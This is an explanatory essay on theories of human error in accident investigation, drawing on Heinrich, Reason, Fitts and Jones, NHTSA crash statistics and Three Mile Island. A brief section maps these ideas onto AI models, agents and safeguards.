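# From blaming individuals to studying organisations and resilience: what theories of human error imply for investigating failures of complex technology, including AI

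## Three views of human error

Theories of human error try to explain how people's mistakes contribute to accidents and what can be done about it. They grew out of factories, cockpits, power stations and hospitals. Investigators rely on them, knowingly or not, in post-incident analysis, which aims to establish what happened in a failure, why, and what should change. Three broad views have shaped that work since the 1930s. The individual-blame view is that most accidents come from the unsafe acts or traits of the people nearest to them. The organisational view is that errors at the point of work result from design, management, pressure and oversight. The resilience view is that safety comes from people and systems adapting to varying conditions, so an investigator has to study successful work as well as failure.

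An invented hospital case shows how the views differ. At four in the morning a nurse needs an anti-nausea drug. The drawer holds two kinds of vial with the same grey cap and nearly identical labels, because the pharmacy changed supplier a month earlier. Without reading the label closely, the nurse injects the wrong drug, one that lowers blood pressure. The patient collapses and spends two days in intensive care. Hospital rules require staff to scan the barcode, but the ward's scanner often fails, and they have got used to typing in the code from the prescription instead. The ward is also one nurse short that night. Since the new vials arrived, the regular staff have been marking the blood-pressure drug with red tape, but the person who restocked the drawer that evening came from another ward and didn't know about the tape.

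An investigator who holds the individual-blame view asks who made the mistake and how that person was careless or inattentive. The inquiry ends at the nurse, who did not read the label. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, lists the usual remedies: posters that appeal to fear, another written procedure, retraining, disciplinary measures and the threat of a lawsuit. He admits that blaming a person is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, suits managers and, in Britain at least, is legally convenient. But he objects that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. If the hospital dismisses this nurse, the replacement will use the same drawer and could make the same mistake.

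On the organisational view, the inquiry begins with the nurse's mistake. The investigator asks why every protection failed on the same night, and traces the failures to a purchasing decision, an understaffed rota and a scanner nobody had repaired. The hospital then buys vials that look different, or at least stores the similar ones apart, and repairs the scanner.

Someone who takes the resilience view would first ask how the ward got this right on all the other nights. The nurses had noticed the hazard and marked the packaging with tape, which worked until someone outside the group took over the restocking. A sensible remedy is to make the marking official and give staff a quick way to raise such problems. The resilience view also gives a reason to distrust some ordinary remedies. A hospital might ban staff from altering drug packaging, for example, and so remove the defence that had protected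 patients for a month. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) warn in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, that people who hunt for failures without knowing how everyday work achieves safety can damage what makes things go right.

### Accident models, causes and contributing factors

Each of these explanations rests on an accident model, a general account of how accidents happen that shapes what an investigator looks for. In *State of science*, a review of some sixty years of research, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) point out that human error looks different depending on the model an analyst uses.

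The best-known organisational model is Reason's. He pictures the defences of a hazardous system (alarms, barriers, trained staff, procedures) as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and shifting. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Their effects are immediate and mostly short-lived. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses built into a system long before an accident, such as the look-alike vials or the unreliable scanner. These are harmless until other events combine with them. The distinction matters in practice because nobody can predict the exact form of the next slip, but anyone who opened the drawer during that month could have spotted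 the vials.

Reason also supplied the common names for the two groups involved. People at the sharp end, such as nurses, pilots and control-room operators, act directly on the process. People at the blunt end shape the tools, rules, resources and goals of those at the sharp end. In medicine, *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) includes hospital administrators, government regulators and insurance companies in the blunt end.

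Investigators do not all use "cause" and "contributing factor" in the same way. Roughly, a cause is an event or condition without which the accident would not have happened, while a contributing factor made the accident more likely or more severe but was not enough to bring it about. Injecting the wrong drug is a cause by any definition. The missing colleague is a contributing factor, since the ward had been short-staffed before without harm and a full shift might have made the same mistake. The vials are harder to classify. With a different cap, the nurse would probably have picked the right drug, so the caps meet the same test for a cause as the injection.

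Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000), in *To Err is Human*, an influential American report on patient safety, hold that even an apparently single error is most often due to several factors coming together. Woods and colleagues count about ten machine failures and several mistaken actions by people in a 1985 near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station. Naming one of these as *the* cause is a choice, which in their account depends on the purpose of the inquiry, the audience, and how things turned out.

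### "Human error" as a verdict

Surveys attribute most accidents to people. The share ranges from 50 to 90 per cent depending on the industry, according to Read and colleagues, and anaesthesia studies cited by Woods and colleagues attribute 70 to 75 per cent of incidents to people. Such figures have persuaded many managers that people are the unreliable part of an otherwise sound system.

These figures count a judgement that people rarely make unless something has gone wrong, or nearly so. Woods and colleagues explain that to call an act a human error is to assert that someone's performance just before the incident was unambiguously flawed and led directly to the bad outcome. On dozens of nights, the nurses on the invented ward had typed in the code instead of scanning, and nobody recorded an error because the patients got the right drug. The same shortcut enters the statistics only on the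 night it ends badly. Mistakes caught in time tend to be left out too. The engineer Jens Rasmussen pointed out that the error frequencies in incident reports count only the errors that nobody detected and corrected before they had consequences. So a figure of 70 per cent shows how often reviewers who knew the outcome attributed it to a person. It is poor evidence of how reliable people are, since hardly anyone keeps a matching count of the accidents that people prevented.

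The word "error" adds to the confusion. Read and colleagues find writers using it for the cause of an accident, for a faulty way of doing the work, and sometimes for the harm itself. When an investigation names human error as the cause, it also tends to stop there, and learning ends with it, as Woods and Cook (1999) describe in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*.

Knowing the outcome determines which acts are called errors, and it also makes people judge the outcome more foreseeable than it was. This tendency, called hindsight bias, affects even people who have been warned about it. The label in the drawer looks like an obvious warning to a reviewer who knows which vial mattered, but at four in the morning it was small print on one object among many.

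The standard corrective is local rationality, the assumption that an action made sense to the person at the time, given their goals, knowledge and attention. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning. The investigator's task is then to reconstruct the situation as the person saw it. The nurse knew the blood-pressure drug by its red tape, so taking a vial without tape from the drawer was reasonable from the nurse's point of view, even though it was the wrong choice.

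Local rationality does not excuse every unsafe act. Reason accepts that some are egregious but thinks the great majority are not. He cites aviation maintenance, where reviewers judged about 90 per cent of quality lapses blameless. He recommends a just culture, a policy of not punishing people for honest errors while still punishing recklessness. Without that protection, staff stop reporting mishaps, and the organisation loses its best source of information about hazards like the vials.

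Hindsight is also a problem for the organisational view, though its supporters sometimes forget this. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable in which an operator types the wrong number and a machine blows up. Enlightened visitors explain that the real failures were those of managers and designers. The managers and designers protest that they followed the rules of their profession, had deadlines and budgets, and could not have known. A small voice adds, "And remember you have the benefit of hindsight," and the visitors do not know what to reply. Similarly, the pharmacy buyer who changed supplier may never have seen the drawer. An investigator who applies local rationality to the nurse but not to the buyer has only moved the blame from one to the other.

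Blaming an accident on human error can lead to remedies that do harm of their own. Woods and colleagues summarise a study of a nuclear plant whose management, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, required staff to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another, so workers were at fault whether they departed from a procedure or followed one that turned out to be inadequate. They coped through a covert system of work, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The study covers a single plant, but the problem is general. A hospital that responded to the vial accident with a stricter scanning rule but left the scanner broken would put its staff in the same position.

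### How old the views are, and who still holds them

People blamed the nearest person for errors long before there were theories of human error. In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later found that observers in general differed widely, because the method of the day required them to combine the sound of a clock with what they saw through a telescope.

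The individual-blame view became a systematic doctrine for industry in the 1930s, when the insurance man Herbert Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of industrial accidents to workers' unsafe acts. Psychologists studying military cockpits were already undermining it in the 1940s. The organisational view gained support from the late 1970s, after a run of disasters that included Three Mile Island, and Reason gave it its best-known form around 1990.

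The resilience view took shape in the 2000s. *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, 2006) named it and set out its programme, treating failure as a result of the adaptations that people must make to cope with a complex world. Sidney Dekker's short history of safety theory, *Global Concept* (Australian Institute of Health and Safety, 2019), places resilience engineering in the 2010s, perhaps because that is when it spread. The view could equally be dated to the 1980s, when social scientists in Berkeley and Michigan began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants that had surprisingly few accidents. Reason, who is usually associated with the organisational view, devoted much of his 2000 article to their findings and took from them the idea that human variability is one of a system's most important safeguards.

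So the dates are rough, and the views overlap and are all still in use. Read and colleagues, who divide the field into four perspectives instead of three, report that the focus on individuals still dominates road safety, where the American regulator assigns 94 per cent of crashes to the driver. The organisational view appears in *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* (2023), a study of 37 drug incidents at one hospital, which recorded poor decisions by staff and weaknesses in organisational processes at almost the same rate, about 48 per cent each. In their white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues think that looking for failures still works for many adverse events, and they want to add the study of what goes right, which they call Safety-II.

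Dekker is more pessimistic about how the theories work in practice. He says almost every approach of the past century began with the system and ended by asking individuals to try harder. Even resilience engineering has led some organisations to complain that their workers are not resilient enough. If he is right, the name of an investigator's method is weak evidence of how they view error, and the remedies in the final report are better evidence.

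### AI models and agents

In some recent accidents, the actor at the sharp end was an AI system. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from training. Developers run very large amounts of data through it and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit the data and the feedback they have chosen. They cannot tell what the model will do in a new situation just by inspecting those numbers. A basic chatbot is a model that answers in text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running commands, that takes many steps on its own towards a goal. An agent can therefore do harm directly, for example by deleting files, whereas a chatbot without tools can do harm only through the person who reads its answer.

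Developers cannot deduce a model's behaviour from its design, so they run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, often in an artificial setting. Safeguards keep a model from causing harm or limit the damage. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, running it on a computer with no internet connection, and requiring a person to approve each payment. Safeguards are slices in Reason's sense, and they have holes. The commands an agent runs are at the sharp end, while the people who chose its training data, tools and permissions are at the blunt end. They may have made those choices months earlier, in another company.

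## Factory accident files and wartime cockpits, 1931 to 1947

In 1911 American states began passing workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work. Employers insured themselves against the cost, so insurers had good reason to prevent accidents. According to the safety historian Carsten Busch in *Revisiting Heinrich's impact on safety* (Safety Labs by Slice), the Travelers Insurance Company employed some 400 to 450 engineers who inspected clients' factories and advised on safety. Herbert Heinrich, who produced the best-known figures supporting the view that individuals are to blame for accidents, worked there from 1913 to 1956.

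Heinrich thought the accident statistics of the time gave those engineers little help. His late-1920s paper for insurance statisticians, *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, describes a worker who removes the guard from the gears of a lathe, against instructions, and gets hurt. The insurers' codes filed such a case under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears. Heinrich wanted the cause recorded as disregard of instruction, because the machine had a guard until the worker took it off. He was right that an engineer can't learn from "gears" why the accident happened. But "disregard of instruction" also leaves out why the worker removed the guard. People take guards off because the guard jams the work, or because they are paid by the piece and it slows them down.

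### One cause for each accident

Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) applied the same thinking to about 75,000 cases, 12,000 taken at random from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He assigned the main responsibility for each accident to either a person's unsafe act or an unsafe mechanical or physical condition, never both. By his count, unsafe acts caused 88 per cent of the accidents, unsafe conditions caused 10 per cent, and 2 per cent were unpreventable.

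In *Reviewing Heinrich*, the safety engineer Fred Manuele (2011) collected the information in the four editions about Heinrich's method. Heinrich advised investigators to stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause". It is unclear how he classified accidents in which a person and a machine both played a part, but the lathe example suggests that he usually attributed them to the person's act.

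Such a preference can make a very large difference. In 80 of 100 hypothetical accident files, someone acted unsafely in a workplace that was also unsafe, as when a worker reaches into an unguarded press to clear a jam.

| What the file shows | Accidents | Cause recorded if the act takes priority | Cause recorded if the condition takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act and unsafe condition | 80 | Act | Condition |
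| Unsafe act only | 8 | Act | Act |
| Unsafe condition only | 10 | Condition | Condition |
| Neither | 2 | Unpreventable | Unpreventable |
| Result | 100 | 88 acts, 10 conditions, 2 unpreventable | 8 acts, 90 conditions, 2 unpreventable |

The third column matches Heinrich's split exactly, although 90 of these accidents involve unsafe conditions and only 88 involve unsafe acts. An investigator with the opposite preference would conclude from the same files that nine accidents in ten come from bad equipment.

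Manuele cites figures from Pennsylvania, where officials recorded both hazardous conditions and unsafe acts as causes. In 1953 they found hazardous conditions in 92 per cent of nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 per cent, so at least 85 per cent must have involved both. In manufacturing in 1960, both figures were above 98 per cent. The figures may be this high partly because whoever filled in the form could nearly always find one of each. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that accidents divide neatly into those caused by people and those caused by machines.

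### Dominoes and the 300-29-1 ratio

Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of five falling dominoes: the person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault such as recklessness, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident itself, and the injury. Removing the third domino stops the row from falling before anyone gets hurt. An employer can do little about a worker's ancestry, so Heinrich's remedy was to remove the third domino, which by his count was nearly always an unsafe act rather than a mechanical hazard.

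His other famous number concerns how often accidents injure people. He estimated that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He sensibly advised factories to act on the accidents that hurt no one. If dozens of people have tripped over the same hose unhurt, a factory can move it before someone breaks a hip.

Later users read much more into the ratio than Heinrich's definitions supported. He defined a "major" injury as any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and a "minor" one as a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year, and who thought this confirmed the ratio, although all 31 were major by Heinrich's definitions.

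Many managers also concluded that cutting small accidents would cut deaths in proportion. But in American compensation data for 1999 to 2003, claims worth more than $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000.

Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In 1931 he said they all had the same cause. In the second edition they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. Manuele doubts that a database of such cases ever existed, since hardly anyone keeps files on accidents that hurt nobody. He also points out that a builder who steps backwards into an open shaft on the tenth floor does not have the ten-in-eleven chance of escaping injury that Heinrich's figures imply.

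Part of the idea still holds under the restriction to similar accidents. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a safety practitioner's commentary on the 1941 edition, argues that near misses of one kind can warn of a serious accident of that kind. A drop in the number of people slipping on a refinery's stairs does not help predict whether the refinery will explode.

### Accident-prone workers and chance

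The domino for personal faults fitted well with accident-proneness, a theory popular at the time that a few people are by nature liable to have accidents and account for most of them. Researchers who counted accidents per worker repeatedly found that a minority had most of them. The obvious remedy was to identify those people and move or dismiss them.

The trouble is that chance alone produces the same pattern. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers who are all equally careful and face equal danger, with an average of half an accident each per year. The Poisson distribution gives the share of workers who will have exactly k accidents when the average is m, as e^(−m) × m^k / k!. With m = 0.5, a typical year looks like this, after rounding:

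| Accidents in the year | Workers | Accidents they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 607 | 0 |
| 1 | 303 | 303 |
| 2 | 76 | 152 |
| 3 | 13 | 38 |
| 4 or more | 2 | 7 |

About 90 workers, or 9 per cent, have two or more accidents, and together they account for 197 of the 500, or 39 per cent. Only bad luck distinguishes them from their colleagues, but a manager looking at that list would see a group of dangerous employees.

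The mistake becomes clear the next year, when the same 90 workers can expect about 45 accidents, the average for any 90 people in the factory, and about 55 of them will have none. If the manager had dismissed them, accidents would have fallen by about 9 per cent, but only because the factory had 9 per cent fewer workers. If they had been sent on a safety course instead, their accidents would have dropped from 197 to 45 and the course would have seemed highly effective.

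None of this proves that people are equally prone to accidents. To show that they differ, a researcher has to find that accidents are more concentrated than the Poisson formula predicts, or that the same people keep having more of them in later years. Even then, the job may explain the difference, since a press operator will have more accidents than a clerk. The strong version of the theory holds that a few inherently accident-prone people account for most accidents. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* (2021) calls it largely discredited.

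### Identical switches in the B-17

In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, still a graduate student, became the first psychologist at the US Army Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. Many B-17 bombers were crashing on landing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Chapanis noticed that the switches for the landing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. After touching down, pilots retract the flaps, which are wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly. A pilot who used the landing gear switch by mistake folded up the wheels instead.

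*How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) describes how Chapanis compared the B-17 with the C-47, a transport aircraft. In the C-47 the two controls were apart and worked differently, and its crews did not make this mistake. The same air force had selected and trained both sets of pilots, so general carelessness could hardly explain why only the B-17 pilots kept retracting the wheels. The comparison was not an experiment, since bomber crews flew different missions and may have come home more tired. But tiredness alone would not explain why they kept making this particular mistake, whereas the design of the B-17's switches would.

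His remedy was to put a small wheel on the landing-gear control and a flap-shaped wedge on the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Aircraft still have such knobs. In Reason's later terms, the original switches were a latent condition within a single cockpit. Decades afterwards, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 drew attention to such weaknesses across a whole plant.

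### What pilots reported to Fitts and Jones

Paul Fitts, another psychologist, arrived in Dayton in July 1945 to help set up the laboratory's psychology branch. In 1947 he and Captain Richard Jones completed two studies of "pilot error", a term their titles put in quotation marks. One study covered 460 errors in operating controls, and the other covered 270 errors in reading instruments.

They collected the accounts through recorded interviews and written reports. For the instrument study, they accepted only detailed accounts of errors that pilots had made themselves or seen someone else make. Every report was anonymous. This evidence was very different from Heinrich's claims files because a pilot had little to lose by admitting a mistake, and nobody had to decide who would pay for it.

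Among the control errors, the largest group, roughly half, consisted of taking one control for another, which was the B-17 problem on a larger scale. Pilots also set a control wrongly, forgot to use it, moved it the wrong way, knocked it by accident or could not reach it. For the instrument errors, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) gives a full breakdown:

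| Type of instrument error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers or a rotating dial | 48 | 18% |
| Reading an indication backwards | 47 | 17% |
| Misunderstanding a hand signal, warning light or radio signal | 37 | 14% |
| Being unable to see the markings properly | 37 | 14% |
| Mistaking one instrument for another, or failing to find it | 36 | 13% |
| Trusting an instrument that was not working | 25 | 9% |
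| Misreading a scale | 15 | 6% |
| Trusting a bodily illusion about the aircraft's position | 14 | 5% |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 11 | 4% |

The most common single mistake was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which accounted for 36 of the 270 cases. Pilots had to combine the readings of several pointers to get the height, as with the hands of a clock. In another 19 cases, pilots misread which way the aircraft was tilting, so their correction made the tilt worse.

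Fitts and Jones found such errors among pilots at every level of experience. They concluded that better design should be able to eliminate most of them, but only after much research. They wanted a better way of showing altitude, a clear sign when an instrument had failed, and tests of whether all pointers should move in a consistent direction. They also gave some attention to the pilots, sending the report to the officers responsible for selection, training and flight safety.

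Their method could not include reports from pilots who died in a crash, and nobody knew how many times pilots had read the altimeter correctly. The percentages therefore describe only the errors that people remembered and chose to report. This only slightly weakens their argument, which, unlike Heinrich's, does not depend on the rates themselves. An engineer who wants to know which dials people confuse needs good examples more than accurate rates.

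All 730 cases in the two studies were human errors because Fitts and Jones had asked only for those. Measured in Heinrich's way, the human share was 100 per cent, but the main remedy was still to change the equipment. The two approaches recorded errors differently, and this affected the remedy. An error recorded as "disregard of instruction" leads to a talk with the supervisor, whereas recording that a pilot "confused the manifold pressure gauge with the tachometer" identifies the instruments involved and leads to a new dial.

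The method also worked outside aviation. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) reports a study that asked people about driving cars and using computers, with questions adapted from Fitts and Jones. The categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors, and drivers and computer users made very similar control errors.

### Heinrich's critics and his defender

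Nobody can now check how Heinrich reached his 88 per cent. When Manuele asked Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the posthumous fifth edition, about the original research, Petersen said that he and his co-author had worked only from the earlier editions. The files were probably poor evidence in any case. Judith Erickson (2011), in *Challenging Heinrich's focus on behaviors*, notes that supervisors had filled in the accident reports. A supervisor who had told the crew to hurry, or had put off a repair, had an incentive to write that the worker was careless. Manuele has read more than 1,700 accident investigations from recent decades and judged the information about causes inadequate in about 80 per cent of them.

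Busch accepts that the insurance data were biased, because people do not file claims that blame themselves. His lengthy defence of Heinrich is based mostly on what else Heinrich wrote. In his *Book review*, Busch describes Heinrich's book as primarily a management book, aimed at senior managers, with many practical instructions on shielding machines. The 1941 edition has nearly 100 pages on machine guarding. One of Heinrich's axioms, quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, is that management has the best opportunity to prevent accidents and should therefore take responsibility for doing so. Busch has also found a paper in which Heinrich calls people the root remedy.

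Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, complains that modern safety writers demand local rationality for workers but rarely apply it to Heinrich. Busch thinks Heinrich concentrated on direct causes because he wanted to give busy managers something simple they could act on. That seems fair, and it makes Heinrich more sympathetic than he appears in many textbooks. It does not make the 88 per cent figure more reliable, and simplifying for managers had a drawback, since retraining a worker is easier than redesigning a process. Busch also reports that during the Second World War Heinrich came close to equating an accident with sabotage.

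Critics can also force cases with mixed causes into one of two categories, but with a preference for blaming the system instead of the worker. Manuele endorses a rule associated with the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, which attributes 85 per cent of problems to the system and 15 per cent to the worker. He says his own reading of accident reports supports a comparable conclusion, but he had found most of those reports inadequate on causes.

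### The 94 per cent of road crashes

People were still repeating estimates like Heinrich's decades later. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia calls human error an important contributing cause in at least 90 per cent of industrial accidents. Iron & Steel Technology (2018) described a training video for foundries that attributed the vast majority of workplace accidents, "in whole or in part", to employees' unsafe acts.

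The most influential modern version concerns driving. In a 2015 memo, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, based on a national survey. NHTSA defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in the chain. It added that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", a passage that Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes.

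Because the driver is usually the last to act before a collision, the definition accounts for much of the result. If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction, the late braking counts as the critical reason, and the headline figure omits the lighting. Heinrich's advice to stop at the first proximate cause worked in much the same way.

Officials soon dropped the caveat. In January 2016 the head of NHTSA, Mark Rosekind, said that a human mistake was the critical factor in 94 per cent of fatal crashes and argued that automated vehicles could help, as FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016) reported. The transport department under Elaine Chao then presented the memo as showing that 94 per cent of serious crashes happened "due to human error", according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. The figure does not show how many crashes a computer could prevent, because a computer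 would also have to cope with the badly lit junction and could make mistakes of its own. But it seemed to show this, which made it very convenient for supporters of self-driving cars.

The same thing had happened to earlier road studies. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a British study from 1980 that put the share at 95 per cent and an American one from 2001 that put it at 99 per cent. David Shinar, who co-wrote another much-cited American study, said that people cited it for the wrong reason. Visual Expert quotes him as saying that the study had identified cases in which different behaviour would have prevented the accident. A different road layout or a lower speed limit would also have prevented many crashes.

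In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American body that investigates transport accidents, publicly criticised the 94 per cent claim. Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reported that within days NHTSA had removed the claim from its materials.

Partial automation has since made it even harder to say how much of a crash is due to the driver, as the argument over the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe showed. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. Both crashes could well have been assigned to the driver in a "critical reason" count. Homendy instead called on manufacturers and federal regulators to change how companies design and monitor such systems, and the board criticised the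 lack of any federal rule requiring the systems to record crash data.

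## Three Mile Island, 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on a river island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979 its newer reactor, Unit 2, lost much of its cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The building around the reactor held nearly all the radioactive material, and the small amounts that escaped had no detectable effect on health. Fitts and Jones had traced pilots' mistakes to particular dials and switches, but the weaknesses at Three Mile Island were spread across the plant and several outside organisations. Experts still disagree about whether anyone could have prevented the accident.

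### How the reactor lost its water

The reactor had two water circuits. In the first, pumps drove water at high pressure past the hot fuel and into steam generators. There it boiled the second circuit's water, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure in the first circuit steady. It held water with a cushion of steam above it, and a relief valve at its top opened if the pressure rose too far. Reactor fuel gives off heat long after the chain reaction stops, so it needs cooling water even after the plant shuts down.

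That night workers were trying to clear a blocked filter in the secondary circuit. About half a minute after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped.

| Time since the pumps stopped | What happened | What the operators could see |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Pressure rises in the first circuit and the relief valve opens | Alarms for the pumps and the turbine |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts itself down | A normal emergency shutdown |
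| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A light indicating that the valve had closed |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps run, but a closed valve blocks each of the two lines | Pumps running, and two lights for the closed valves, one of them hidden by a maintenance tag |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start adding about 1,000 gallons a minute to the first circuit | Falling pressure, but a rising water level in the pressurizer |
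| 4½ minutes | Operators stop one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute | The pressurizer still filling |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds the closed feedwater valves and opens them | Steam generators that had boiled dry |
| 73 to 101 minutes | Operators turn off the main coolant pumps | Pumps shaking badly, because steam had mixed with the water |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The crew closes a backup valve and stops the leak | Pressure starting to recover |

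The light that misled the operators was a safety improvement. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow explains that the plant added it after the same valve had failed once before. But the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to open or close. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the signal to close was sent and the light changed, but the valve stayed open.

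A thermometer on the valve's drain pipe gave another clue, since escaping steam would heat the pipe. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, which kept the pipe hot, so the staff treated the high reading as ordinary. This was an example of what Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. The operators also read the temperature as 230 degrees Fahrenheit, when a computer printout showed 285. The printout came too late to help, as the printer was at one point an hour and a half behind.

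The most damaging decision was to cut the emergency water. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This normally works because the pressurizer fills only when the rest of the circuit is full. But when there is a leak at the top of the pressurizer, pressure falls and water elsewhere in the circuit turns to steam, which pushes the remaining water up towards the leak. The pressurizer then fills while the core loses water.

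Training had taught the operators to fear a full pressurizer. If water fills the whole circuit, which operators call "going solid", there is no steam to cushion changes in pressure, and violent changes can damage the pipes. When they saw the water level climbing, they concluded that there was too much water and turned the pumps down. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to separate the urgent ones from the rest.

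The crew had still not worked out what was wrong when a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve. At 6.22 they closed the backup valve behind it. By then the top of the core had been without water for some time and much of the damage had happened. Early that afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the reactor building and sharply raised the pressure. One operator later testified that they "kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument fault, which was a reasonable guess because other instruments were faulty that day.

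### Operator error and the Kemeny Commission

Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, held a press conference two months later. According to Perrow, the company said that one valve had failed, that the plant was equipped to deal with the failure, and that the accident happened because the operators did not follow correct procedure. The British energy secretary blamed "stupid errors".

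President Jimmy Carter had meanwhile appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. A news report of the time, *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, gave the commission's main conclusion that people were more at fault than equipment. These people included the plant's managers, the reactor's builder and the federal regulator, so the commission did not agree with Babcock & Wilcox, although the headline could easily suggest that it did.

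The commission concluded that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have stayed covered. The commission then asked why trained operators had reduced the pumps' flow. It found that their training prepared them for normal operation and gave too little attention to serious accidents. The simulator they had practised on could not show a pressurizer filling while the pressure fell, so they had never seen the pattern they faced that morning. The procedures were confusing, and some important gauges in the control room were on the back of a panel, out of sight of the main desk.

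The commission went further in its criticism of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. The NRC had concentrated on equipment and on dramatic accidents such as the sudden break of a large pipe. It had paid little attention to small leaks that last for hours, although these are more likely and depend much more on what the operators do. It also had no systematic way of learning from incidents at other plants. A chapter later published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, similarly criticised regulation for lulling managers into neglecting their own responsibilities.

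Perrow thought the commission was still too hard on the operators. He cites a study by the Essex Corporation for the NRC, which concluded that the operators' errors came from inadequate equipment design, information, procedures and training rather than from deficiencies in the operators. The two inquiries agreed on most of the facts but differed over whether poor training makes operators less responsible for their errors, a question that more technical detail could not have settled.

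In line with its wider diagnosis, the commission recommended that a single administrator replace the NRC's five commissioners, that accredited institutions train operators, and that the industry set and enforce its own standards of excellence. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect plants and share lessons among them.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

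Eighteen months before the accident, on 24 September 1977, the relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar Babcock & Wilcox reactor. According to an NRC record, the cause was a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel gave off far less heat, and the operators found the open valve before the core was damaged.

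A Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly investigated. He realised that cutting the water had been a mistake and suggested in a memo that the company warn every plant with this equipment. Only one colleague replied, and he had misunderstood. Another engineer, Bert Dunn, then wrote a stronger memo in February 1978, thirteen months before Three Mile Island. He called the matter very serious and drafted a rule that operators should leave the emergency pumps on until either pressure and temperature were back to normal or another set of pumps had been supplying more water for ten minutes.

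The memo went to the company's customer service division, where the staff worried that Dunn's rule would make pressurizers go solid. They referred the question to a manager named Karrasch and waited for months. When an engineer finally asked him about it at the water cooler, Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer did not know which problem he meant. The company sent the warning to its customers only after the accident.

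The local rationality of the operators is easy to see. Perrow sees it in Karrasch's conduct too, though Karrasch insisted that nothing had gone wrong with communication. His office had many urgent matters, several of them created by new safety rules, and this one had a low priority. The NRC alone was receiving about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety. Perrow also points out that the correct instruction was less obvious than it looks. When another plant followed the new rule a few months after the accident, the result was dangerous, and the company revised the rule to be closer to the old one.

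### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission, but he came to a bleaker conclusion. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He thought better operators, managers and equipment would prevent many accidents, but some would happen anyway because of how the system was built.

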